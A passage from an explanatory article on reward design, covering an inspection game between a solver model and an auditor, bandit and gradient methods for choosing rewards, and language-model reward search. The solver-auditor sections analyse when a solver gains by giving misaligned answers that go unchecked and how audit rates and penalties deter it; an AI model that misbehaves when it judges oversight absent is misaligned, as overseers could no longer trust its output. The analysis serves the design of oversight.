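| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, punishment 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, punishment 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
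| Inspection, punishment 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, punishment 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Heavier punishment reduced inspection, but much less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which it was not predicted to affect. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) introduced an experimental design to test the same theory. Agarwal and colleagues give similar summaries of that experiment, a 2015 follow-up by Rauhut, and a 2013 study of bonuses and fines by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues: higher punishment reduces inspection, while offenders respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

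To explain the gap, Rauhut and Junker simulated agents that estimated the other side's behaviour from their own past rounds. When these agents always chose the better option, theft and inspection rates swung around the equilibrium and matched it on average. When about half of each decision was random noise, the simulations came close to the human results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. However, they chose the amount of noise to fit the data and acknowledge that its form affects the results, so the simulations offer only a possible explanation.

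The same effect appears in the solver-auditor game if the learners keep some randomness in their behaviour. Suppose both learners train with Thoma and colleagues' entropy term, weighted by λ, so that I₁ and I₂ replace the gain g in the earlier formula. With the starting rewards and λ = 0.5, the two probabilities balance at 68% alignment and 44% checking. Doubling the penalty gap moves them to 84% and 33%, so the penalty now affects both agents, as it did in Leipzig. With λ = 0.1, the same doubling raises alignment only from 66% to 72%. The paradox is a good guide only for learners that respond sharply to small differences in reward.

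Economists and physicists are still working on the puzzle. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations. That result may not apply to a trained solver and auditor, because they are not a population of competing strategies.

### Why the best state does not last

The designer would most like a state in which the solver is always aligned and the auditor never checks. To see whether this state can last, Agarwal and colleagues examine all four states in which each agent always behaves the same way. The margins in the table are calculated from the starting rewards.

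| State | What happens next | This state lasts only if |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, unchecked | I₂ = 0.9, so the auditor starts checking | r_catch ≤ r_audit |
| Misaligned, checked | I₁ = 1.5, so the solver becomes aligned | Ω ≥ r_A − r_M and r_catch ≥ r_audit |
| Aligned, checked | I₂ = −0.6, so the auditor stops checking | r_audit + r_fp ≤ 0 and Ω ≤ r_A − r_M |
| Aligned, unchecked | I₁ = −0.5, so the solver becomes misaligned | Ω = 0 |

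Each state leads to the next, and the fourth leads back to the first. In the fourth state, p_audit is zero, so the solver is never penalised and its margin is −Ω under any reward profile. The designer's favourite state is therefore not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards if Ω is positive.

The designer could make the third state last by rewarding the auditor for checks that find nothing. The solver would then stay aligned, but the auditor would have to check every response. Agarwal and colleagues consider this undesirable when a check is an expensive procedure, such as a debate between models or a human review.

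### Should the rewards change during training?

Agarwal and colleagues infer from this analysis that the rewards should change over time. Under fixed rewards, no pure state lasts, and the learners may circle around the mixed equilibrium instead of settling at it. But neural networks change their behaviour gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues argue that a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards could hold the pair near the aligned and unchecked state, even though that state is not an equilibrium.

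The lack of a pure equilibrium is a weak reason for changing the rewards, because a fixed profile can put the mixed equilibrium very close to the designer's ideal state. With r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0, r_audit = 0.01 and a penalty gap of 50, the equilibrium has 99% alignment and 1% checking. The designer's value there is 0.967, compared with 1 in the ideal state. Agarwal and colleagues note that a suitable profile can put the equilibrium anywhere in the square of possible probabilities, though the networks may be unable to reach it.

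Reaching it would be hard in practice. At those rates the auditor catches an error about once in 10,000 responses, so neither agent gets much information to learn from. A changing reward has the same problem near that state. It can't act on the solver directly once checks have stopped, so the controller must either keep checking from stopping or get the auditor to check again first.

Changing the rewards quickly has the same overall effect as holding them at their average, because both margins are linear in the rewards. If the designer alternates between penalty gaps of 1 and 3 before behaviour has had time to shift, the solver gets the same overall push as from a constant gap of 2. Slower alternation can have a different effect, but whether it helps depends on the timing.

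Changing the rewards in response to the agents' behaviour is more promising. Suppose the designer measures how often the auditor checks, raises the auditor's reward when the rate falls below 5% and lowers it when the rate rises above 5%. When the solver is nearly always aligned, this means rewarding some checks that find nothing. With a penalty gap of 20, the solver's margin at a 5% rate is 0.05 × 20 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training pushes the solver towards full alignment. If the auditor adapts quickly enough, the pair can settle at full alignment with 5% of responses checked, which is worth 0.935 to the designer. The designer could also fix the checking rate from outside, through random review, and then Becker's original reasoning would apply.

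The search that Agarwal and colleagues use for their language models does not follow such a rule, because it receives only one overall score after each block of training. The standard bandit methods they cite aim to do about as well as the best fixed profile. The search might still stabilise the learners by switching profiles at useful moments, but the analysis of the game does not show that it will.

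A drifting Ω is a separate reason to revise the rewards, and Agarwal and colleagues allow Ω to vary over time. In this game, however, a change in Ω alters only the equilibrium rate of checking, unless Ω exceeds the penalty gap and deterrence fails altogether. The designer could guard against that with a large fixed gap. Such a gap looks harmless in the basic game because the solver cannot abstain, but in the three-task example, an excessive penalty made the learner abstain on questions worth answering.

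The case for changing rewards also rests on the assumption that an unchecked misaligned response earns the full r_A. Suppose the designer can give it a lower reward, r_U. When the auditor never checks, the solver's margin becomes r_A − r_U − Ω. With r_A = 1, r_U = 0 and Ω = 0.5, this margin is +0.5, while the auditor's margin at full alignment is still −0.6. The aligned and unchecked state is then an equilibrium under fixed rewards, and training pushes both agents back towards it after small deviations.

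This is possible when the designer has an answer key for every training question. Agarwal and colleagues had one in their coding experiment because they ran tests on every program the solver wrote, and their reward profiles included a separate entry for errors the auditor missed. Their argument for changing rewards is therefore strongest in domains where only a check can reveal a mistake, and the coding experiment doesn't represent such a domain.

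### A judge that makes mistakes

In those domains the check itself is likely to be unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues extend the game to a fallible judge, which could be a human, a stronger model or a debate. The judge finds against wrong answers with probability κ_tp and against right answers with probability κ_fp, which must be lower. The solver is unreliable too. With probability ε, below one half, an attempt to be aligned produces a wrong answer or a misaligned attempt happens to produce a right one. The solver's margin becomes

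I₁ = p_audit(1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

Errors by the solver and the judge therefore weaken the penalty. With ε = 0.1, κ_tp = 0.8 and κ_fp = 0.2, it falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of its former strength. To keep the solver's margin at zero, either the auditor must check 52% of responses instead of 25% with the gap at 2, or the designer must raise the gap to about 4.2 with checking at 25%.

The auditor now earns r_catch whenever the judge finds against an answer, even if the judge is wrong. If that happens with probability m, the auditor's margin is

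I₂ = m·r_catch − (1 − m)r_fp − r_audit,

where m = κ_tp − α(κ_tp − κ_fp), and α = ε + (1 − 2ε)p_align is the probability that the answer is right. With the starting rewards, this margin is zero at m = 0.4, which corresponds to an alignment rate of 71%. Alignment is higher than the 60% found with a perfect judge because mistaken verdicts keep checking profitable when there are fewer real errors to find. Only 67% of the answers are actually right.

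Noise can also reverse the effect of the auditor's reward. Even if the solver always tries to be aligned, the judge rejects 26% of its answers, some because of real mistakes and some because of false verdicts. Once r_catch exceeds about 1.81, that rejection rate makes every check worthwhile, and the game has a pure equilibrium in which the solver always tries to be aligned and the auditor checks everything. Doubling r_catch to 2 raised the designer's value from 0.155 to 0.363 with a perfect judge, but lowers it from 0.142 to −0.22 with a noisy one, because the auditor also checks the 90% of answers that are right.

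## How can the search work when the designer sees only noisy scores?

In the three-task example and the solver-auditor game, the best rewards came from formulas that required facts about the learners. A designer who doesn't have those facts can still try a profile, see how the learners turn out and use the result to choose the next one. Agarwal and colleagues write the loop in four steps:

1. A picker chooses a reward profile r from the allowed set.
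2. The learners train under r for T steps.
3. The designer scores the trained learners on fresh samples, which gives a noisy estimate y of the induced value.
4. The picker adds the pair (r, y) to its records.

The search treats everything between the profile and the score as a black box. The designer needs no model of the learners, and the score can come from a human judge or from a program that has no derivative. The drawback is that each trial yields only one number, which depends partly on luck.

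In the three-task example, penalties of 2 and 4 have induced values of 0.367 and 0.333. If the designer scores each on 100 random questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.087, so the worse penalty, 4, scores higher about 35% of the time. Cutting the standard error to half the true difference would take about 2,750 questions per penalty. Larger differences are much easier to detect. With 100 questions each, a penalty of 1, which is worse than 2 by a wider margin, scores higher than 2 only 9% of the time.

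### Exploration and regret

Because of this noise, the designer can't simply try every profile once and keep the winner. Repeating the profile that looks best so far is called exploitation, and trying others to find out more about them is exploration. Bandit methods are rules for dividing trials between the two. The usual measure of their performance is regret, the total value lost by not choosing the best profile r* every time. After K trials,

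Regret(K) = [Φ(r*) − Φ(r₁)] + [Φ(r*) − Φ(r₂)] + … + [Φ(r*) − Φ(r_K)].

Suppose a search of ten trials uses a penalty of 1 three times, 2 four times and 4 three times. Its total regret is 3 × 0.167 + 3 × 0.033 = 0.6. If the picker never learned, total regret would grow in proportion to the number of trials. With a good bandit method, the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero.

Regret is a sensible measure when the learners are already in use during the search. If the designer cares only about the reward chosen at the end, a bad trial wastes nothing but computing time, so the picker can explore more.

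### Four picking rules

Let n_a be the number of times the picker has tried profile a, μ_a the average score of those trials, and t the number of trials so far. UCB1 chooses the profile with the largest value of

μ_a + α√(ln(t + 1)/n_a),

where α sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for profiles with few trials. Suppose that after 12 trials the penalties 1, 2 and 4 have average scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.34, from two, four and six trials. With α = 0.3 their totals are 0.490, 0.540 and 0.536, so UCB1 tries the penalty of 2 next, although 4 has the higher average.

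UCB1 assumes that each profile's scores are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. It gives old scores the same weight as new ones, so it reacts slowly if a profile becomes more valuable later in training.

EXP3 drops that assumption. It gives each of the L profiles a weight w_a and chooses profile a with probability

p_a = (1 − η)·w_a/(sum of all weights) + η/L,

where η lies between 0 and 1 and guarantees some exploration. After a trial with score y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, EXP3 multiplies the chosen profile's weight by exp(ηy/(L·p_a)). Dividing by p_a gives a rarely chosen profile more credit on the few occasions when the picker tries it, which makes up for the trials it missed. Scores may change from one trial to the next in any pattern, as long as they stay in range. The guarantee is correspondingly modest: EXP3 does about as well as the best single profile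 held throughout, and even this needs a careful reading when past choices change the learner. A variant called EXP4 also uses other statistics from each trial, such as the rate of uncaught errors.

Thompson sampling explores by drawing a random score for each profile and trying the profile with the highest draw. In its Gaussian form, each score comes from a normal distribution with mean μ_a and variance σ²/(n_a + 1). A profile with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen even if its average is low. The method assumes that each profile has a fixed mean value and that the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation σ. In a small simulation of the solver-auditor game, Agarwal and colleagues found that several bandit methods ended at similar values, but Thompson sampling reached that level early.

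Discounted Thompson sampling gives recent scores more weight, on the assumption that values drift. It keeps a discounted total score S_a and a discounted count N_a for each profile a. After every trial, it multiplies all the totals and counts by a discount γ below 1, then adds the new score to S_a and 1 to N_a for the profile just tried. The next draw for each profile has mean S_a/N_a and variance σ²/(N_a + 1).

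For example, consider two profiles with γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.6. Profile A has S = 0.9 and N = 3, for a mean of 0.30, and profile B has S = 0.8 and N = 2, for a mean of 0.40. The picker tries A, which scores 0.5.

| | S | N | Mean | Standard deviation of next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.31 | 0.9 × 3 + 1 = 3.7 | 0.354 | 0.277 |
| B | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.400 | 0.359 |

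The chance that the picker tries A again rises from 41% to 46%. B's mean hasn't changed, because its total and count shrank by the same factor, but its next draw is more variable. The longer a profile goes untried, the more likely the picker is to draw an extreme score for it, so the picker eventually tries it again.

The discount also limits the picker to ten trials' worth of evidence across all profiles, however long the search runs. Each trial multiplies the sum of all the counts by 0.9 and adds 1, so the sum settles where N = 0.9N + 1, which is N = 10. If the picker tries eight profiles equally often, as many as in the main experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, each gets 1.25 trials' worth of evidence. With σ = 0.6, each draw then has a standard deviation of 0.4. A profile that is better than another by 0.03 gets the higher draw only 52% of the time, even if both means are exactly right.

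A discount of 0.99 would extend the memory to 100 trials but make the picker slower to respond to real changes. The designer could also lower σ from 0.6, which is far too high if each score averages 100 answers. Setting σ to 0.07, close to the actual noise in such a score, would raise the 52% to 68%.

### Fresh starts and warm starts

The choice between these rules depends partly on where the learners start each trial. If they always start from the same weights, a profile's score varies only by chance, as UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling assume. Each score then estimates the value of training under r for T steps from those weights.

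Starting training afresh for every trial takes many steps. In the three-task example, a penalty of 1.2 took roughly 900 steps to overtake a penalty of 4. A search with 80 fresh trials of that length would take 72,000 training steps. With a warm start, the designer could use 80 trials of 50 steps each, or 4,000 steps in total.

However, the score that takes less compute also reflects the earlier profiles. A penalty of 1.2 scored much better after training at 4 than from the original start, and the picker would count all of that improvement in favour of 1.2. Damage carries over too. If a harsh penalty has taught a learner to abstain almost every time, the learner makes few attempts, so a better profile has little behaviour to reinforce.

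A search with fresh starts finds a reward that the designer can reuse on a similar learner, whereas a search with warm starts produces a trained learner. Neither the last profile in a warm-start search nor the one with the highest average is guaranteed to produce that learner from scratch.

In *DORB*, Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) trained text-writing models with a warm start, keeping a single model in training throughout while EXP3 chose which of three automatic metrics would be its reward in the next round. When the task was to write questions about a paragraph, the metrics were the new question's word overlap with a reference question, the probability that it paraphrased the reference, and the probability that another model could answer it correctly. The designer's value was the average of all three on validation data. To put the scores on EXP3's scale, Pasunuru and colleagues set the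 20th percentile of recent scores to 0 and the 80th to 1.

They also measured BLEU-4, another measure of word overlap, which was not used as a reward. The model trained with EXP3 scored 18.68, against 18.36 for alternating between the metrics and 18.31 for choosing one at random. Human raters gave its questions 4.56 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.40 under alternation, while coherence hardly differed. These gains are small, but the gain over random choice suggests that the variety of rewards was not the whole explanation. In a second version, each metric had its own bandit. The bandit for improving word overlap did not favour the word-overlap reward, which suggests that training on the other two metrics helped as well.

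*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) saves computing time without mixing the training histories of different rewards. It keeps a separate policy for each candidate reward. When the picker selects a reward, only that reward's policy trains, resuming where it last stopped and continuing for a hundredth of a normal training run. A bad candidate therefore uses only a few short blocks of training.

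GPT-4 wrote sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards for each of six simulated control tasks, and the total budget was 5, 10 or 15 normal training runs. At the largest budget, the resulting policies scored 56% higher than those from the simple method of training every candidate to the end. They also matched or exceeded policies trained on rewards written by experts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the search reached the experts' level on one processor in about the time the simple method took on up to eight.

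D³RB selected rewards best in these experiments, with EXP3 close behind. D³RB tries to keep regret balanced across candidates, so a weak candidate trains only until its regret reaches that of the best one. With 48 or 96 candidates for a walking task, D³RB still consistently found a good reward, while EXP3 spent too much of the budget exploring and UCB sometimes committed to the wrong candidate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a regret guarantee. Suppose the best candidate has trained for n blocks. With probability at least 1 − δ, provided the confidence intervals for the scores hold, the regret accumulated on any one of the K candidates is at most

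6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1)·ln(K ln T/δ)),

where T is the total number of blocks, c is a constant, and d measures how much regret the best candidate itself builds up while learning. If d stays the same, four times as much training only about doubles the bound, so the average regret per block falls.

The guarantee assumes that the best candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as every other candidate's at every stage of training. That excludes the case where exploration matters most, in which one reward leads early and another overtakes it, as with the penalties of 1.2 and 4. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for exploration with a reward that does well at first and then stalls. Their experiments may include such cases, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

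There is little evidence that warm starts improve the final result when the number of training steps is fixed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices on nine robotics tasks, and starting each run from the best policy so far was not among the four that clearly helped. The paper also describes two compromises. ROSKA starts each policy from a blend of the previous best weights and random ones. LaRes gives each reward its own agent but lets the agents share their experience, and it uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent gathers more.

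### Rewards on a continuous scale

A picker that chooses from a fixed list can only find profiles on that list. If a reward has d numerical entries, the designer can instead treat r as a point in d-dimensional space and try to move it so that Φ increases. This requires the gradient of Φ, the direction in which Φ rises fastest, but the designer can observe only scores.

In 2005 Abraham Flaxman, Adam Kalai and Brendan McMahan showed how to estimate a gradient from one score per step. Draw a random direction u of length 1, train under the slightly altered reward r + δu, and compute

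g = (d/δ)·Φ(r + δu)·u.

A single g is nearly useless as an estimate of the slope because it comes from only one score. But over many random directions, the steps towards higher scores outweigh the steps towards lower ones. The average of g is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of Φ, whose value at each point is the average of Φ within a distance δ. If Φ has a bounded slope and is concave, so that the search can't get stuck on a lower peak, the regret after K trials grows no faster than K^(3/4).

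The two-point estimate uses a pair of trials on opposite sides of r:

g = (d/2δ)·[Φ(r + δu) − Φ(r − δu)]·u.

The two-point estimate is much less noisy than the one-point estimate because subtracting the two scores cancels the part they share. For a small δ, the mean squared length is about d²Φ²/δ² for the one-point estimate and d times the squared length of the true gradient for the two-point estimate. The one-point value depends on the size of Φ itself, so adding 10 to every score would make that estimate far worse without changing the problem. Independent noise with variance s² in each score adds d²s²/δ² to the one-point value and d²s²/(2δ²) to the two-point value.

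The following table shows how many trials it takes for the random error in the averaged estimate to fall to the size of the gradient. An estimate with that much error is still poor. The counts are for a Φ that is about 0.3 and close to linear, a gradient of length 0.1, and δ = 0.5.

| Reward entries | One-point, s = 0.05 | Two-point, no noise | Two-point, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 920 | 8 | 33 |
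| 12 | about 5,300 | 22 | 166 |

When scores are noisy, the number of trials grows roughly with the square of the number of entries, even for the two-point method. Subtracting a running average of past scores from the one-point score lowers the one-point method's figures to about 30 and 155, but only if that average is accurate and the learners aren't drifting.

Warm starts complicate the two-point method because both trials must begin with identical learners. If the second trial continued from the first, the difference between the scores would include the effect of the first trial's training. The designer therefore has to copy the current weights and train a separate copy in each trial.

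The size of the perturbation also matters. In the three-task example, Φ is flat on either side of its jump at a penalty of 1.14. At a penalty of 1, a perturbation of 0.1 gives identical scores at 0.9 and 1.1, so the estimated gradient is zero. With a perturbation of 0.5, the scores come from penalties of 0.5 and 1.5, on opposite sides of the jump, and the estimate is 0.167, which points towards the better penalties. Agarwal and colleagues note that these methods need Φ to meet conditions such as smoothness, which it may not do when rewards produce sudden changes in behaviour.

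### When each trial is expensive

If the designer can run only 20 trials, neither gradient estimate helps much with a reward that has 12 entries. Bayesian optimisation is the usual alternative when there are only a few numbers to choose and few trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For every untried reward r, the model predicts a value m(r) and a standard deviation s(r), on the assumption that similar rewards have similar values. A score for a penalty of 2 therefore also informs the prediction for a penalty of 2.1, whereas the bandit rules above treat the two as unrelated.

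A common way to choose the next trial is expected improvement:

EI(r) = E[max(0, Φ(r) − b)],

where b is the best value found so far. Suppose b = 0.34. One reward has a predicted value of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has a predicted value of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Their expected improvements are 0.014 and 0.042, so the second gets the next trial even though its prediction is lower than the best value so far. If it turns out badly, the designer has lost one trial and still has the earlier reward.

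The method relies on similar rewards having similar values of Φ. A sudden jump in Φ distorts the model's estimates for rewards on both sides of the jump, and with warm starts the same reward can have different values at different times. The number of trials needed to cover the space also rises quickly with the number of entries. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) reject statistical models of this kind for rewards written as computer code, because fitting one would first require many full training runs. They also point out that random perturbations would change only the numbers in a reward program, not its structure.

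### Searching over reward programs

Many rewards are programs. A program can calculate the distance between a robot's hand and an object, count it only under certain conditions and combine it with other terms. One way to search over programs is to copy the better ones with random changes, as in biological evolution.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) applied genetic programming to the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had searched exhaustively. Each program took the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs and returned a reward, and the programs in each generation competed on fitness across many versions of the grid. The evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, which had tried only a coarse set of values. When the programs also received the agent's position, progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but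 the final reward was slightly better. Adding up to four irrelevant random variables slowed the search only a little. Niekum presents these as early results in a deliberately small world, where testing a reward takes little computation.

Language models made program search practical for harder tasks because they can use a task description and the simulator's code to write plausible rewards from the start, instead of making random changes. In *Eureka* (2023), which established the pattern, GPT-4 wrote a batch of rewards, normally 16 according to *RF-Agent* (2026), and the system trained a policy on each. It then returned the best reward to GPT-4 for revision, with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training. The resulting policies did at least as well as those trained on human-written rewards in 15 of 20 hand-manipulation tasks and in every task of a second set. Most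 of the rewards that outperformed the human ones correlated only weakly with them.

Later systems changed how the search uses past results, and some returned to bandit methods. RF-Agent arranges past rewards in a tree and uses upper confidence bounds to decide which to develop further. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines rewards within each one.

It was hard to tell which of these changes helped until *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on up to 21 robotics tasks. Most searches trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, while the other methods' results were hard to tell apart. CARD, which used only about a tenth of the training steps, did worse, but by less than that difference would suggest.

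Only four of the 30 design choices in the same study had a clear benefit, and all four were simple. They included giving the language model a summary of the feedback instead of the raw record, and keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward. Testing 24 combinations of choices on four tasks led to ERA-S, a method that combines a few simple choices and ranked above all six published methods. It still ranked above them when the tasks used in development were left out. However, all the tasks were in robotics, and the study did not systematically vary the language model.

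Repeated revision was useful mainly on hard tasks. When the search was limited to 16 candidate rewards, how it divided them into rounds made no difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst result. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the one supplied with the benchmark. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten, and rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not generally score better.

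Li and colleagues give the language model more control of the search. In a tree search in the style of *RF-Agent*, they found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in any later prompt. In their system, ARBO, a language-model agent can look up the score, training curves and error messages of every past candidate, and it keeps notes on what it plans to try next. A fixed schedule still determines when it tries to improve the best reward and when it starts afresh. The agent can't run the evaluation itself or alter the record of scores.

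With the same number of candidates, ARBO's success rate on ten hand-manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the five earlier methods, and its score on running a power grid was 192.8% higher. Weak methods lower that average, which makes it easier to beat than the best of the five. ARBO was also not included in the *Bird's-Eye View* comparison, where extra complexity often did not help on new tasks, so its advantage still needs an independent test.

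## How can the search use gradients through the learning process?

A search that uses only scores needs many trials when the reward has many entries. A designer who also has access to the learner's weights and update rule can use far fewer, because one trained learner is enough to compute the slope for every entry. These slopes form the hypergradient, the derivative of the induced value with respect to the reward, including the effect of the reward on what the learner learns.

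The chain rule splits the hypergradient into two factors:

dΦ/dr = (dW/dθ) · (dθ*/dr).

The first factor is how the designer's value changes with the learner's weights. This is an ordinary policy gradient with the designer's value in place of the agent reward, so standard methods can estimate it from samples of behaviour. The second factor is how the trained weights would change under a slightly different reward. The designer can't observe this change without training again, and the methods below differ mainly in how they calculate it.

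### Differentiating the end point of training

Suppose each training step changes the weights in proportion to Δ(θ, r), such as the policy gradient under reward r. Training settles where this update is zero:

Δ(θ*(r), r) = 0.

The equation holds for every r, so when r changes slightly, θ* must shift by just enough to keep the left-hand side at zero. Differentiating with respect to r gives

H · (dθ*/dr) + A = 0,

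where H = ∂Δ/∂θ is how the update responds to a change in the weights and A = ∂Δ/∂r is how it responds to a change in the reward. Solving for dθ*/dr and substituting into the chain rule gives the implicit formula:

dΦ/dr = −(dW/dθ) · H⁻¹ · A.

A is the push that the new reward gives the learner's weights, and H is how strongly training pulls them back towards the old end point. If the pull is weak, a small change in the reward moves the weights a long way.

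The formula is easy to apply to the three-task example once the learner's choice is soft. Add an entropy term with weight λ = 0.5, also known as the temperature, and let θ be the log-odds of answering a task. The learner's gain from answering is g = p − c(1 − p) + 0.5, including the built-in pull. Its update is then

Δ = g − 0.5θ,

which is zero at θ = 2g. Here H = −0.5 and A = −(1 − p), so dθ*/dc = −2(1 − p). At a penalty of 1, the calculation is as follows.

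| Task | Chance of answering | dθ*/dc | dW/dθ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | −0.2 | 0.0150 | −0.003 |
| Middle | 80% | −0.8 | 0.0053 | −0.004 |
| Hard | 55% | −1.4 | −0.0413 | 0.058 |

The products add up to about 0.05, so the designer should raise the penalty. A higher penalty loses a few good answers on the easy and middle tasks, but it prevents many more bad ones on the hard task.

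With the original hard choice, Φ is flat between its jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero everywhere, including at a penalty of 1, except at the three thresholds, where it does not exist. Gupta and colleagues describe the same difficulty for reinforcement learning in general, because a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged. They recommend smoothing the response with either an entropy term or a penalty on large weights.

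Softening also moves the best penalty. If the designer keeps following the gradient at λ = 0.5, the penalty climbs to about 3.27. This suits a learner that still answers some hard tasks at random, but a learner that always takes the option with the higher expected reward would abstain on the middle task at that penalty. At λ = 0.1 the best penalty is about 1.93, which works for both learners, but the slope nearly vanishes far from the jump. At a penalty of 0 it is 0.0004, compared with 0.028 at λ = 0.5. A designer could start with a high λ and lower it during the search.

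### The cost of the inverse

The awkward part of the implicit formula is H⁻¹. A small network with 10,000 weights has an H with 100 million entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Gupta and colleagues avoid this with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the sum 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x):

−H⁻¹ = η[I + (I + ηH) + (I + ηH)² + …],

where I is the identity matrix and η is small enough for the series to converge. Standard software can multiply H by a vector without ever writing H down. Each term therefore costs about as much as a few ordinary gradient calculations, and both computing time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of weights.

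Cutting the series short introduces an error. In the three-task example with η = 0.1, the first ten terms give only 40% of the learner's true response. When H is much larger in some directions than in others, a short series estimates the response almost correctly where H is large but underestimates it where H is small, so the estimated response can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong size. Gupta and colleagues used a series of order five in all their main experiments.

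The implicit formula also assumes that training has reached its end point. Gupta and colleagues instead ran 15 policy updates after each change of reward, starting from the previous policy. They argue that the error stays bounded if the weights are close to the end point. Softening helps keep them close because the end point then moves only a little with each change of reward.

### Differentiating through the training steps

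The alternative is to follow the weights through training. If each step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηΔ(θₖ, r),

then the effect of the reward on the weights, Dₖ = dθₖ/dr, builds up according to

Dₖ₊₁ = (I + ηHₖ)Dₖ + ηAₖ, with D₀ = 0.

At each step, the reward affects the weights directly through Aₖ, while the effects of earlier steps carry forward through the bracket. The unrolled formula for the hypergradient after T steps is

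dΦ_T/dr = (dW/dθ_T) · D_T.

This formula gives the exact slope of the value after T steps, without needing an inverse or assuming that training has finished. The usual way of computing it takes a lot of memory because it stores every intermediate set of weights. Gupta and colleagues built an unrolled version of their method and measured how its time and memory grew with the number of steps. The unrolled version learned well, but they do not recommend it.

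Near the end point, H and A hardly change from step to step, so unrolling T steps gives the first T terms of the Neumann series. Unrolling only a few steps therefore has the same problem as using only a few terms of the series.

### Short-horizon bias

Unrolling only a few steps saves memory, but it changes the objective to finding the reward that gives the best learner a few steps from now. Researchers call the resulting error short-horizon bias, and Gupta and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Yuhuai Wu and others that analysed it.

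If the softened three-task learner has already finished training at a penalty of 1, unrolling gives a slope that is too small but has the correct sign. Unrolling one step gives 5% of the true slope, ten steps give 40% and 50 steps give 92%.

The error is worse early in training. Suppose the penalty is 4 and the learner still answers each task 90% of the time. Each step then adds 0.1Δ to the log-odds.

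| Steps unrolled | Slope of the designer's value at c = 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.001 |
| 10 | +0.019 |
| 50 | −0.004 |
| Complete training | −0.006 |

A penalty of 4 is too high for this learner, so the true gradient is negative. But after ten steps the learner still answers the hard task 43% of the time, and a higher penalty would stop those answers sooner. The ten-step gradient is therefore positive, and following it would make the final result worse. Scoring penalties after 50 steps of the original learner also favoured fast learning, and shortening the horizon to one or ten steps strengthens that bias.

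A short horizon is sometimes right. For example, a designer whose goal is performance over the next ten steps should use the ten-step slope.

### PGRD: differentiating through planning

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced the earliest of these methods, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design). PGRD avoids the problem by working with agents that plan instead of learning a policy. The agent uses a model of the world to look d steps ahead, scores each action, and makes higher-scoring actions more probable. When the reward changes, the scores change at once, so there is no training run to differentiate.

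The score of action a in situation o, looking d steps ahead, is its immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best action that could follow. Its derivative has the same form:

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ × the average of ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b),

where o′ is the next situation according to the model and b is the best action there. Suppose moving right leads to a certain square with probability 0.9 and γ = 0.95. Adding 0.1 to the reward for everything the agent does on that square raises the one-step score of moving right by 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0855. The agent can compute such derivatives while it plans. PGRD then keeps a fading record of how the reward influenced recent actions and, whenever the designer's own reward arrives, adjusts the agent's reward to make those actions more probable.

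Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the worm-foraging grid, first with the worm always visible. Food was never more than six steps away and, as in their earlier experiment, changing the reward helped only planners that looked fewer than six steps ahead. When the reward had a separate entry for every situation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible result within 5,000 steps. A compact reward based on how recently the agent had visited each place worked faster for planners that looked three to five steps ahead, but shallower planners never reached the best possible result with it.

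The designer can even correct a wrong model through the reward. Let C(o, a) be any set of scores that would produce good behaviour. The designer sets

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ × the average of max C(o′, a′),

where the average uses the agent's faulty model. Planning adds back exactly what the second term subtracts, so the final scores equal C. In the experiment, the agent's model left out the walls between corridors. PGRD still reached the optimum at every depth tested, but it took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and the agents that planned furthest ahead learned slowest. In that case an agent that ignored its model altogether did best during training.

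PGRD also helped in Acrobot, an arm-swinging task, where planning six steps ahead with an adapted reward worked better than adapting the reward without planning. These results come from small problems with models the agent can search step by step. Most later work uses agents that learn a neural-network policy, so the designer has to differentiate through training.

### LIRPG and BiPaRS: one or a few updates

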